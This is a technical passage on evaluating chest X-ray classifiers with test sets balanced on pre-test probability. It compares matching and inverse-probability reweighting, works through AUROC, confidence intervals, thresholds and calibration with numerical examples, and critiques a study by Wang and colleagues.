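### One probability or several variables

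Researchers can also balance a test set directly on a suspected confound, without a history-only model. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) does this for brain scans with a method called confound-isolating cross-validation. In one test, a model predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the confound was age. Older people tend to score lower, so a model that infers age from the scan can appear to measure intelligence.

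Their algorithm starts with all the participants and randomly removes four at a time, with a higher chance of removing people whose combination of age and score is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. When a fifth of the participants remain, they become the test set, and the model trains on everyone else. Among 608 participants, the correlation between age and intelligence was −0.67 at the start, −0.17 after half were removed, and close to zero in the final test set.

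On ordinary test sets, the model's average error was 4.10 points, compared with 6.05 for models trained on shuffled scores. On the confound-isolating sets, the errors were 4.31 and 4.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that predicted age from scans, with head movement as the confound, kept nearly all of its accuracy on such sets. The procedure can therefore distinguish a model that depends on the confound from one that can use other information.

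Chyzhyk and colleagues also warn that when the label and confound are very closely related, the algorithm may select nearly the same people every time, so repeating the test adds little. Their test sets for the intelligence model overlapped by 36%, compared with the 20% expected from unrelated draws. Matching can have the same problem. In the 2,000-patient example, every matched set contains the same 500 high-risk negatives, and only the 100 low-risk negatives can vary.

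Their method becomes difficult with several confounds because it has to estimate how all of them vary together, so they recommend balancing on the strongest one. Matching on exact combinations of variables also becomes difficult as variables are added. The five patient facts from the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues give 120 combinations if they are divided into five age bands, three bands of body mass index, two sexes, and yes or no for pain and for a recent fall. Many of those combinations would contain no suitable match. A discharge summary has thousands of words, so it would give far more combinations.

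Pre-test probability avoids this problem by reducing the whole history to one number. The idea comes from propensity scores, which estimate a patient's probability of receiving a treatment. Chyzhyk and colleagues also cite propensity scores as a precursor of their method. Among all patients whose true probability of a positive label given their history is 30%, 30% are positive, whatever else their histories contain. Once this probability is fixed, the rest of the history gives no further information about the label. With an estimated probability, this is only approximately true.

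Matched patients may still differ greatly. One might have a 40% risk of effusion because of heart failure, and the other the same risk because of cancer. These differences should even out over many pairs, but may not in a set of a few hundred. If researchers know that a variable such as sex or scanner type matters, they can restrict probability matching to patients with the same value for that variable.

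However, adding variables can create a correlation that did not exist before. For this reason, Chyzhyk and colleagues warn against balancing on anything that is a consequence of both the image and the label. An example would be a drug that a doctor prescribes after seeing both the X-ray and the diagnosis. Using only context from before the image was taken prevents this.

### How the negatives change

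Matching breaks the link between history and label by making the negatives resemble the positives. In the 2,000-patient example, high-risk patients make up 36% of the negatives in the standard set and 83% in the matched set. The average pre-test probability among negatives rises from 24% to 43%, which is the same as the average among positives.

For a well-calibrated model, the size of this shift equals the Brier skill score, which is 0.19 in the example. We can use the same relation to roughly estimate the shift in the real data. For pleural effusion, with a skill score of 0.132, close matching would raise the average pre-test probability of the negatives from about 20% to about 33%. For pneumonia, with a skill score of 0.007, the average would rise by less than one percentage point.

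Part of any drop in AUROC after matching may come from the larger share of high-risk negatives, which Wang and colleagues suggest are especially difficult to read. Suppose a model flags 80% of the positives in both risk groups. It also wrongly flags 10% of the low-risk negatives and 40% of the high-risk ones, whose old scars and thickened linings resemble disease. It raises 290 false alarms among the 1,400 negatives in the standard set (21%) and 210 among the 600 in the matched set (35%). For a yes-or-no model, AUROC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it doesn't, so it falls from 0.796 to 0.725.

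Matching also changes the share of positives to one half. This does not affect AUROC directly, but it makes calibration on the matched set almost meaningless. Wang and colleagues report that the calibration error of their image model for atelectasis rose from 0.017 to 0.245 after matching, and treat this as part of the general decline. But 18% of the training images were positive, so the model's probabilities were bound to be too low for a set in which 50% are, and most of the increase probably has nothing to do with context.

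Discarding cases can also make a model look better than it is. Snoek and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict sex from brain scans of 217 people. They removed participants until brain size and sex no longer correlated significantly, which left 117 in one of their two analyses. They expected the classifier to do worse, since brain size is a good guide to sex, but in that analysis it often did better. To see why, they simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one with the largest effect, in which the score rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier had misclassified 75% of the removed cases but only 20% of the remaining ones. The procedure had mostly removed difficult cases, and the real scans showed the same tendency.

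Snoek and colleagues concluded that researchers should not control confounds by discarding cases. They preferred to subtract from each brain measurement the part that brain size predicts, estimating that part from the training data only. Chyzhyk and colleagues found that subtraction can remove too much. When they predicted age in a large British dataset after subtracting the effect of head movement, the average error was 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years for shuffled ages. On their confound-isolating test sets, the error was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 for shuffled ages. Subtraction also changes the model's input, whereas context balancing is meant to test a finished model on real images.

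The objection applies less strongly to matching on pre-test probability. Snoek and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the reduced data, while Wang and colleagues trained on the full training set and matched only the test cases. And if many negatives have nearly the same probability, the choice among them should not depend on how hard their images are. Researchers can test this by comparing the false alarms among the kept and discarded negatives within a narrow band of pre-test probability. A clear difference would mean something besides risk influenced the selection.

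### Patients paired with themselves

The time cut-off that Wang and colleagues set may also influence which negatives are matched, because it gives all X-rays from one admission the same pre-test probability. If a patient's X-ray is positive on Monday and negative on Thursday during one admission, the two probabilities are equal, and no other patient's X-ray can be a closer match. An algorithm that minimizes the total difference in probability will therefore include such negatives in the matched set, as long as there are positives with the same probability to pair them with.

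The Thursday image may not be a true negative, because the negatives include cases in which the report omitted the finding or called it uncertain. A radiologist who described an effusion on Monday might write on Thursday only that a feeding tube is in the right place. The fluid may still be there, and a model that correctly detects it would be scored as wrong.

Positive labels can be wrong as well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) shows a report from the same database in which the doctor had asked about pneumonia and the radiologist found nothing to suggest it. The software still labeled the image positive. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of the labels for the study and often disagreed with them.

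A fairly small number of mislabeled negatives could noticeably lower the measured AUROC. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on correctly labeled cases, but a fifth of the matched negatives actually show the finding and score just like the positives. The model would rank a positive above one of these mislabeled negatives only half the time on average, so the overall AUROC would fall to 0.78.

The study's published description mentions no rule against pairing a patient with themselves, so this may have happened, and the released code should settle the question. One result suggests that it did. Patient history barely helps predict an enlarged cardiomediastinum (skill score 0.001), so matching should hardly change the negatives. Yet the image model's AUROC for this finding fell from 0.707 to 0.589 on the matched set, while it was 0.704 on a set that Wang and colleagues balanced by reweighting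 all the cases. Something besides pre-test probability probably made the matched negatives harder, and repeated images of the same patients are a plausible cause.

Researchers can prevent two images from the same patient from being paired by assigning them a matching distance far above every real difference. This isn't enough, because a patient's doubtful negative could still be matched to another patient's positive, and AUROC would compare it with every positive in the set, including any from the same patient. A safer rule is to draw one image per patient at random before matching, then repeat the whole procedure with new draws. Another safer rule is to accept as negatives only images whose reports explicitly rule out the finding. For pneumothorax, that would still leave several negatives for each positive.

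Pairs from the same patient are still worth keeping for a separate analysis, because the two images share the same bones, pacemaker and earlier history. If radiologists confirm that the fluid was there on Monday and gone on Thursday, a model that ranks the images correctly can't have used any of these shared features to do it.

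## Balancing by reweighting every case

Matching discards most of the negative cases, whereas reweighting keeps every case and changes how much each one counts. A positive case counts for more if the patient's history was unsuspicious and for less if any doctor would have expected it. To set the weights, researchers first describe the population that the weighted test set should imitate.

### The target population

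Write X for the image, Y for the label, C for the pre-test probability and P for their joint distribution in the data. Wang and colleagues define a second distribution, Q, by these conditions:

1. Label and pre-test probability are independent, and each keeps its overall distribution: Q(Y, C) = P(Y) · P(C).
2. Among patients with the same label and the same pre-test probability, the images are distributed as before: Q(X | Y, C) = P(X | Y, C).

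In the example of 2,000 patients, 30% are still positive under Q and half are still in the high-risk group. But now 30% of each group are positive, instead of 10% and 50%, so the history no longer predicts the label.

No real hospital has patients like this. If disease became three times as common in the low-risk group, the new cases might be milder than the old ones or have other causes. The second condition rules this out by definition, so the extra low-risk positives look just like the 100 in the data.

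### Deriving the weight

The weight of a case is the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P. Both can be split into three factors:

P(x, y, c) = P(x | y, c) · P(y | c) · P(c)

Q(x, y, c) = P(x | y, c) · P(y) · P(c)

The first and last factors cancel in the ratio, which leaves:

w(y, c) = P(Y = y) ÷ P(Y = y | C = c)

The factor for the images has dropped out, so researchers don't need a model of what X-rays look like. They need only the overall share of positives, π, and each patient's pre-test probability, p. A positive case gets the weight π ÷ p and a negative case (1 − π) ÷ (1 − p).

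These weights turn averages over the data into averages over the target population. For any quantity g that depends on the image, label and context, multiplying by w replaces P with Q in the sum:

E_P[w · g] = Σ w · g · P = Σ g · Q = E_Q[g]

Wang and colleagues took π from the training set and p from their calibrated history-only models. They scaled the weights to add up to the number of test cases and passed them to the standard scoring functions of scikit-learn, a Python library.

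### Weighted AUROC

Each positive–negative pair counts by the product of its two weights, because the two cases are drawn independently. For a positive case *i* and a negative case *j*, let r_ij be 1 if the model ranks them correctly, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. Then:

weighted AUROC = Σ w_i · w_j · r_ij ÷ (Σ w_i · Σ w_j)

The double sum runs over all positive–negative pairs. For the 2,000 patients, the weights are:

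| Cases | Number | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk positives | 100 | 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 | 300 |
| High-risk positives | 500 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 | 300 |
| Low-risk negatives | 900 | 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78 | 700 |
| High-risk negatives | 500 | 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 | 700 |

The model that recovers only the risk group scored 0.74 because it correctly ranks the 450,000 pairs of a high-risk positive and a low-risk negative. Each of these pairs now counts 0.6 × 0.78, or about 0.47, for a total of about 210,000. The 50,000 pairs of a low-risk positive and a high-risk negative, which it ranks wrongly, count 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each, for a total of 210,000. All other pairs are ties, so the weighted AUROC is 0.50.

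The share of positives, π, appears in the weight of every positive case, so it cancels out of the AUROC, as does any overall scaling of the weights. A wrong value of π would still distort the calibration error, which depends on how many positives the weighted set contains.

### The effective number of cases

Reweighting keeps all 600 positives, but half of their total weight now rests on 100 patients. The result is therefore less certain than 600 positives would suggest. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally steady average:

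effective number = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

For the positives, this gives 600² ÷ (100 × 3² + 500 × 0.6²) = 333. The negatives fall much less, from 1,400 to 1,286. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for AUROC.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, the share of positives that remains effective equals the harmonic mean of all patients' pre-test probabilities divided by their ordinary mean. Here that is 16.7% ÷ 30%, or 56%. Very small probabilities sharply lower the harmonic mean, so a test set with many patients at almost no risk can lose most of its effective positives.

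### The same weights in training

Researchers who compare treatments used this weight long before context balancing, because doctors don't assign treatments at random. Austin and Stuart (2015), in *Moving towards best practice when using inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW)*, explain that weighting patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received creates a synthetic sample in which treatment is independent of the measured patient characteristics. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes a "stabilized" version with the overall share of treated or untreated patients in the numerator. Replacing "treatment" with "label" gives the weight derived above.

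In 2021 two teams used it to train image classifiers that would not depend on a known shortcut. Makar, Packer and colleagues, in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call the target population the "unconfounded distribution". Their weight, P(y) · P(v) ÷ P(y, v), where v is the shortcut, is the same formula in another form. In one experiment they trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays selected so that 90% of the women had it and 90% of the men did not. They tested the networks on data in which sex did not predict pneumonia. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.62 and weighted training 0.69. Adding a penalty that discouraged the network from representing men's and women's images differently raised it to 0.75.

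The benefit of the weights alone is uncertain, because the standard error for ordinary training was 0.066 over five runs. Makar and colleagues note that weighting alone would remove the dependence on the shortcut with enough data, but that its results vary a lot in smaller samples. This is partly why they added the penalty.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define the same target population, which they call the "nuisance-randomized distribution". A nuisance is a variable whose link with the label may change from place to place. They mixed two public X-ray collections so that 90% of the pneumonia images came from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. An ordinary network got 37% of the test images right, worse than guessing. Their method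 treats the image border as the nuisance and combines the weights with a penalty. It got 61% right, which they consider too low for clinical use.

Puli and colleagues also prove that a model can still make some use of a nuisance after reweighting. Some features mix signs of the label with signs of the nuisance, and knowing the nuisance helps a model interpret them, even if the nuisance does not predict the label by itself. For example, a chest X-ray model might recognize the traces of an old operation and so avoid mistaking a scar for fluid. Such a model could keep a high AUROC on a context-balanced set while still using the patient's history.

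An alternative to changing the weights is to change the inputs. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which builds on the setting of Makar and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite a text, changing only the shortcut, such as the names and pronouns in a biography. Doing this with X-rays would require a list of the features to edit, and context balancing is meant to make such a list unnecessary.

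### Extreme weights and clipping

The weights of surprising cases have no upper limit. If the patient with an estimated 0.03% chance of a pleural effusion had turned out positive, that image would have had a weight of 0.23 ÷ 0.0003, or about 770, in a test set with roughly 4,800 positives. Clipping reduces such weights by raising probabilities below a chosen floor to the floor and lowering those above a chosen ceiling to the ceiling. Wang and colleagues used a floor of 0.001 and a ceiling of 0.999, which would have cut the weight to 230, still a large value. For fracture, which is much rarer, the same floor limits the weight of a positive to 18.

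A few extreme weights can create imbalances that did not exist before weighting. *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures* compares heart patients at two kinds of hospital. Three quarters of its weights were below about 1.6, but the largest was 505. The two groups differed in age by no more than 10% of a standard deviation before weighting and by 27% afterwards. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the largest weight to 9.95 and the largest difference in any characteristic to 7.6%.

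Surprising cases are also the most likely to have wrong labels. Suppose the labeling software marks 2% of truly negative images as positive. Among the 2,000 patients, about 18 of the 100 low-risk positives would be errors, compared with 10 of the 500 high-risk positives. Errors would make up 5% of positives in the standard set and in the matched set, which keeps every positive, but 10% in the reweighted set. These errors may cause part of any drop in AUROC after reweighting. Radiologists could check this fairly quickly by rereading the 50 or so images with the largest weights.

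### Errors in the probabilities

Clipping too tightly or using inaccurate probabilities leaves some of the correlation between history and label. The table below shows the results of applying different estimates to the 2,000 patients, whose true risk is either 10% or 50%. The last column gives the weighted AUROC of the image model that recovers only the risk group, which should be 0.50.

| Estimates for the two groups | Mean weight of positives | Effective positives | AUROC of the risk-group model |
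|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% (correct) | 1.00 | 333 | 0.50 |
| 20% and 50% (clipped at 20%) | 0.75 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 20% and 40% (too cautious) | 0.88 | 544 | 0.64 |
| 5% and 55% (too confident) | 1.45 | 203 | 0.39 |
| 30% for everyone (uninformative) | 1.00 | 600 | 0.74 |

Overconfident estimates make the weights overcorrect, so high-risk patients make up a larger share of the weighted negatives than of the weighted positives. Any model that uses the history then scores lower for doing so. Matching would have balanced the test set perfectly with both sets of miscalibrated estimates, because they still separate the groups.

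If the probabilities are correct, the mean weight should be close to 1 among the positives and among the negatives, so a mean far from 1 in either group is a warning sign. *The roll-out of a health insurance program and its impact* uses the same check and cites an earlier warning that mean weights drift away from 1 when the groups overlap too little. Researchers should compute the means before any scaling, because scaling the weights to add up to the number of cases, as Wang and colleagues did, forces the overall mean to 1.

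The weights in the last row of the table pass this check and keep the effective sample size equal to the number of cases, but they have no effect. The history-only model would also score 0.50 on the weighted set, so detecting the problem would require a second, better history-only model.

Overfitting can produce equally useless weights. A flexible model may memorize its training cases and give each one a probability of 1 for its true label. Every positive then gets the same weight, as does every negative. Puli and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting, dividing the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained on the others. Wang and colleagues did not need cross-fitting because they weighted only test patients, who were not used to train the history-only models.

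Adding a model of the outcome can offer some protection against bad weights. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that a reweighted AUROC can be poor when the weights are poorly estimated. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) derives a "doubly robust" estimate of AUROC, which combines the weights with an outcome model and remains valid if either is correct. This estimate is meant for applying results to a population with different patient characteristics, so it would need adapting for context balancing.

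### Histories with only one label

Reweighting can't create cases that don't exist. If every patient with a certain history is positive, there are no negatives with that history to reweight, even though the target population includes them. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes logical gaps from gaps that arise by chance. For the finding "support devices", a permanent pacemaker in the patient's notes produces a gap close to the first kind, since the device will be on the next X-ray too. A small test set with no low-risk positives has a gap of the second kind.

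Such a gap is easy to overlook because it leaves no case with an extreme weight. If all 1,000 low-risk patients in the example were negative, and the high-risk group stayed the same, the weights would range only from 0.5 to 1.5. The positives would all have the same weight, so their effective number would be the full 500. But the model that recovers only the risk group would still score 0.75, down from 0.83 before reweighting. The gap would show in the mean weight of the positives, which would be 0.5 instead of 1.

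The remedy is to remove everyone in that range of pre-test probability, whatever their label, and to state that the result applies only to the remaining patients. Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, compared methods on the records of 11 million patients starting drugs for high blood pressure. They used 160 outcomes that the choice of drug should not affect, so any apparent effect was an error. Weighting did well when they removed patients at both extremes of probability regardless of treatment, but it had the highest error rate of any method when they removed the patients whose actual treatment was most surprising. Deleting low-risk positives and high-risk negatives as outliers would be the equivalent mistake in context balancing, because the balance depends on those cases.

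### Choosing between reweighting and matching

In the reweighted set, half of the positives and half of the negatives are high-risk, the same share as in the whole hospital. In the matched set, 83% of each group is high-risk, the same share as among patients who turn out to be ill. A model that does worse on high-risk patients will therefore usually score lower on the matched set. For example, the yes-or-no model from the previous section falls from 0.796 to 0.775 after reweighting and to 0.725 after matching.

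Reweighting is the better choice when the question is about all patients who get the X-ray, as long as the history-only model's probabilities are well calibrated and both labels occur at every level of risk. It also keeps the original share of positives, so calibration remains meaningful. Matching is safer when the history-only model ranks patients well but its probabilities are unreliable, or when a handful of low-risk positives would dominate the result. It also suits a hospital that wants to use the imaging model mainly on patients who doctors already suspect have the disease.

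Overlap weighting, another method that Li and colleagues tested, is a compromise between the two. It weights each case by the probability of the label the case does not have, so a positive counts 1 − p and a negative counts p. No weight can exceed 1, so clipping is unnecessary. For the 2,000 patients, this balances the groups perfectly and leaves 561 effective positives instead of 333. High-risk patients make up 74% of both the weighted positives and the weighted negatives. The method still needs calibrated probabilities, and the result mainly reflects patients whose history leaves the diagnosis most uncertain.

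In the drug comparisons, overlap weighting and weighting with both extremes removed had the lowest error rates, and one-to-one matching was also among the best methods overall. Li and colleagues found no method best everywhere and recommend running several as a check. For a context-balanced test, that means reporting both the reweighted and the matched AUROC, each with the share of high-risk patients in its set.

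## Comparing AUROC on the standard and balanced sets

Both matching and reweighting change how often each kind of positive–negative pair occurs, so a model can have a lower AUROC on a balanced set without ranking any two patients differently. Splitting the AUROC by kind of pair helps show where a drop comes from.

### AUROC as a weighted sum over pairs

Sort the patients into risk groups by pre-test probability. Let u_a be the share of all positives who belong to group *a*, and v_b the share of all negatives who belong to group *b*. Let A_ab be the pairwise AUROC, the probability that a positive from group *a* gets a higher score than a negative from group *b*, with ties counted as half. Then:

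AUROC = Σ u_a · v_b · A_ab

The sum runs over every combination of groups. If the choice of cases within each group doesn't depend on how hard the images are, balancing changes the shares but not the pairwise AUROCs. Matching keeps the positives' shares and gives the negatives the same shares. Reweighting gives both positives and negatives the shares found among all patients.

Of the two models considered so far for the 2,000 patients, one responded to the risk group and the other to the disease. Suppose a third model responds to both. Within either risk group, it ranks a positive above a negative 80% of the time. It ranks a high-risk positive above a low-risk negative 95% of the time, but a low-risk positive above a high-risk negative 50% of the time.

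| Positive from | Negative from | Pairwise AUROC | Share of pairs, standard | Share of pairs, matched | Share of pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 0.80 | 29.8% | 69.4% | 25% |
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 0.95 | 53.6% | 13.9% | 25% |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 0.50 | 6.0% | 13.9% | 25% |
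| **AUROC of the set** | | | **0.86** | **0.78** | **0.76** |

More than half of the pairs in the standard set consist of a high-risk positive and a low-risk negative, the easiest kind for this model to rank. In the balanced sets, these pairs are no more common than pairs of a low-risk positive and a high-risk negative, which the model ranks no better than chance.

### Why both balanced figures are below 0.80

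Both figures are below 0.80, the model's AUROC on pairs of patients with the same risk, because balanced sets still contain mixed pairs, in which the patients come from different risk groups. The two kinds of mixed pair are equally common in a balanced set, so the AUROC over all mixed pairs is the average of 0.95 and 0.50, which is 0.725. Mixed pairs make up 28% of the pairs in the matched set and 50% in the reweighted set, so the reweighted AUROC is lower.

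The pairwise figures are what we would get if the model added a response to the risk group to its response to the disease. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width. A pairwise AUROC of 0.80 then means that positives score, on average, 1.19 standard deviations above negatives in the same risk group. If being high-risk raises any patient's score by another 1.19 standard deviations, low-risk positives and high-risk negatives have the same average score, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. High-risk positives score 2.38 standard deviations above low-risk negatives on average, which gives 0.95. The shift lowers AUROC by 0.30 in the first comparison but raises it by only 0.15 in the second, because the model would already rank 80% of those pairs correctly without it.

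In the standard set, the shift helps nine times as many pairs as it hurts, so it raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86. In a balanced set, the risk group is unrelated to the label, so the shift only adds noise to the score. Of the drop from 0.86 to 0.78 on the balanced set, 0.06 therefore comes from losing the shift's benefit and 0.02 from the added noise.

*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) shows this effect in a simulation of a test that works equally well at two centers but gives higher readings for healthy patients at one of them. When 36% of patients at one center and 83% at the other were ill, pooling the data made the test look better than it was at either center. When half the patients at each center were ill, pooling made it look worse. A reweighted set resembles the second case, with risk groups in place of centers.

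Ignoring the matching in matched data can lower AUROC considerably. In *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed a breast cancer study in which patients and controls had similar ages. Dense breast tissue is associated with cancer, but it also becomes less common with age. The AUROC for breast density was 0.54 when they ignored the matching and 0.60 when they compared only women of similar age. For a lung cancer risk score, in a study matched on age and sex, the AUROCs were about 0.7 and 0.80. Brentnall and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the score's correlation with age.

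### Comparing only patients with the same risk

Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed a measure that leaves out the mixed pairs. The covariate-adjusted AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative with the same value of a covariate, which here is the pre-test probability. In terms of risk groups:

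adjusted AUROC = Σ u_a · A_aa

The within-group AUROC averages the AUROCs from each risk group, weighted by the group's share of all positives. For the 2,000 patients, this gives 0.80. The model that recovers only the risk group gets 0.50, as it does on the balanced sets. Matching doesn't affect the result as long as it keeps all the positives, because the weights depend only on how the positives are divided among the groups.

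Janes and Pepe stress that matching alone does not adjust for the matching variables. The analysis has to adjust for them, or the AUROC will be biased downwards. Their later article, *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, calls this adjustment "essential".

With a matched set, the simplest estimate is the share of positives that score higher than their own partner, which Brentnall and colleagues used for one-to-one pairs. Researchers would first need to rule out pairs drawn from the same patient. Without a matched set, they can compare positives with negatives within narrow strata of pre-test probability. They can also follow Janes and colleagues by finding each positive's percentile among negatives with the same pre-test probability, then averaging the percentiles to get the adjusted AUROC. If few patients share the same probability, researchers can estimate the percentiles by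 regressing the negatives' scores on pre-test probability.

The choice between the adjusted and the balanced AUROC depends on how doctors will use the score. The adjusted AUROC is based on a curve that uses a separate threshold at each level of risk, chosen so that the false-positive rate is the same at every level. That suits a doctor who knows the patient's history and can judge whether a score is high for someone with that history. If a hospital plans to use one threshold for everybody, the shift in scores between risk groups will cause false alarms and missed cases, which the balanced AUROC reflects.

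Neither AUROC directly measures clinical usefulness, since doctors don't have to pick the ill patient out of a pair. Janes and colleagues prefer to report the share of positives detected at a fixed false-positive rate. One of Janes and Pepe's examples is a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), evaluated on 429 men who later developed prostate cancer and 1,287 controls of nearly the same age. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the controls at every age, the test detected 27% of the cancers.

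Wang and colleagues report no adjusted AUROC, but they give the AUROC of their main image model for the bottom quarter, middle half and top quarter of pre-test probability. For all 13 findings, the AUROC is lower on the matched set than in all three strata. For edema, it is 0.900, 0.887 and 0.812 in the strata and 0.749 on the matched set.

Noise from a shift in the scores probably explains only part of this gap. At a single threshold, the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of the edema negatives in the bottom quarter and 12.9% in the top quarter. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, nearly the same as in the example, where it lowered the AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.04. The shift should have lowered the AUROC on the reweighted set at least as much, but the AUROC there was 0.861. The strata are wide, so history still helps the model a little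 within each one, but the gap is further evidence that something besides pre-test probability, perhaps repeated X-rays of the same patients, made the matched negatives harder to classify.

### Uncertainty in the difference

The quantity of interest is the difference between two AUROCs from overlapping sets of patients. The usual way to find its uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the existing one:

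1. Draw patients at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn.
2. Compute the AUROC on this sample as it stands.
3. Rebuild the balanced set from the same sample, by matching again or by applying the weights, and compute its AUROC.
4. Subtract the balanced AUROC from the standard one.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval.

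Step 3 matters most for matching. If researchers resample a finished matched set instead, they treat its negatives as fixed, although a slightly different test set would have supplied different ones. The history-only model can stay the same, since it was trained on other patients, but the interval then leaves out uncertainty in the pre-test probabilities. A resample omits about 37% of the patients on average, which makes close matches a little scarcer. Running the balance check on some resamples would show whether this is a problem.

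Resampling by patient is necessary because two X-rays of one patient provide less information than X-rays of two patients. X-rays of one patient show the same heart, pacemaker and often effusion, so the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. For a simple average, having *m* images per patient with a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*. With five images and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the correct interval is 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the images as independent. Janes and colleagues likewise resampled children when analyzing newborn hearing tests, because most children had two tested ears.

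The hearing data also show why overlapping intervals don't settle whether two AUROCs differ. The two tests had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.601, each with a standard error of 0.026. If the estimates had been independent, the standard error of their difference would have been 0.037. It was only 0.021, because a sample of children that was hard to classify with one test tended to be hard to classify with the other. The actual difference of 0.028 was still too small to be significant. But if it had been 0.06, with the same standard errors, the interval for the difference would have excluded zero, running from about 0.02 to 0.10, even though the separate intervals overlapped.

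Wang and colleagues computed intervals for the difference from 10,000 bootstrap samples, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives fixed. They don't mention resampling by patient or repeating the matching, so their intervals may be too narrow. On the other hand, resampling the two sets separately may have made the intervals too wide. After reweighting, the decline was significant for six of the 13 findings, and exactly six findings have separate intervals that don't overlap. For pneumothorax, the AUROC fell from 0.879 (0.867 to 0.891) to 0.857 (0.841 to 0.872), so the intervals overlap slightly. One might expect this pattern if they resampled the sets separately. Using the same patients for both sets in each draw could well make more of the declines significant.

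Testing many findings requires a correction. If none of 13 AUROCs had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 49% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each finding then needs a 99.6% interval, which is nearly one and a half times as wide as a 95% interval. About 19 of 10,000 resampled differences lie beyond each end of that interval, but with 1,000 resamples only about two would, too few to estimate its limits reliably. Researchers who test both balanced sets have 26 comparisons to correct for, unless they choose one set as the main analysis beforehand.

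### Sensitivity and the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of positives that a model flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it doesn't flag. Papers often report sensitivity at 95% specificity. On a balanced set, this figure depends on whether researchers keep the threshold from the standard set or choose a new one that restores 95% specificity. Applied to the 2,000 patients, with the bell-curve scores described above, the two approaches give these results:

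| Set | Sensitivity, threshold kept | Specificity, threshold kept | Sensitivity, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 95% | 45% |
| Matched | 45% | 90% | 31% |
| Reweighted | 32% | 93% | 27% |

Keeping the threshold shows what would happen in a hospital that has already set one. Sensitivity can't change, because the matched set contains the same positives, so the whole effect appears as false alarms. Resetting the threshold measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and the whole effect then appears as missed cases.

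The choice between one threshold and separate thresholds can even reverse a comparison between strata. When Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each stratum, their model detected 60% of edema cases in the bottom quarter of pre-test probability and 30% in the top quarter. With a single threshold, it detected 25% and 52%. High-risk patients had higher scores whether or not they had edema, so specificity at the single threshold fell from 99% in the bottom quarter to 87% in the top quarter.

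Wang and colleagues report that sensitivity for pleural effusion fell from 0.608 on the standard set to 0.488 after balancing by reweighting and 0.393 after balancing by matching. They must have reset the threshold for each set, because specificity is 0.95 in all three, although the heading calls the threshold "global". Some of the other sensitivities are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. For cardiomegaly, sensitivity on the standard set is 0.638, but the three strata that make up that set have sensitivities of 0.047, 0.193 and 0.403 at a single threshold. The sensitivity for the full set should lie within the range of its strata, but for seven of the 13 findings it doesn't, which suggests that the two analyses used different model outputs.

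### Calibration and the share of positives

One-to-one matching raises the share of positives to 50%, and this alone ruins calibration. If 10% of patients have a finding and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%, the model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier skill score of 0. Randomly discarding negatives, regardless of history, until half of the cases are positive raises the calibration error to 40 percentage points and lowers the skill score to −0.64, although neither the model nor the link between history and label has changed.

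Studies that sample patients by outcome have the same problem. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) examined nested case–control studies, which keep the patients who had an event but only some of those who did not. The ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.69 in the full cohort but 18.38 in the case–control data, as though the model had underestimated the risk eighteenfold. Weighting the patients brought the ratio back to 1.68. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues found a larger bias when the controls were matched, but weighting could correct that too.

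The same distortion appears in the chest X-ray results. For atelectasis, the Brier skill score of the image model was 0.180 on the standard set, 0.147 on the reweighted set and −0.137 on the matched set. Only the small drop after reweighting is likely to reflect the broken link with history. Precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is also misleading on a matched set, where it usually looks too high.

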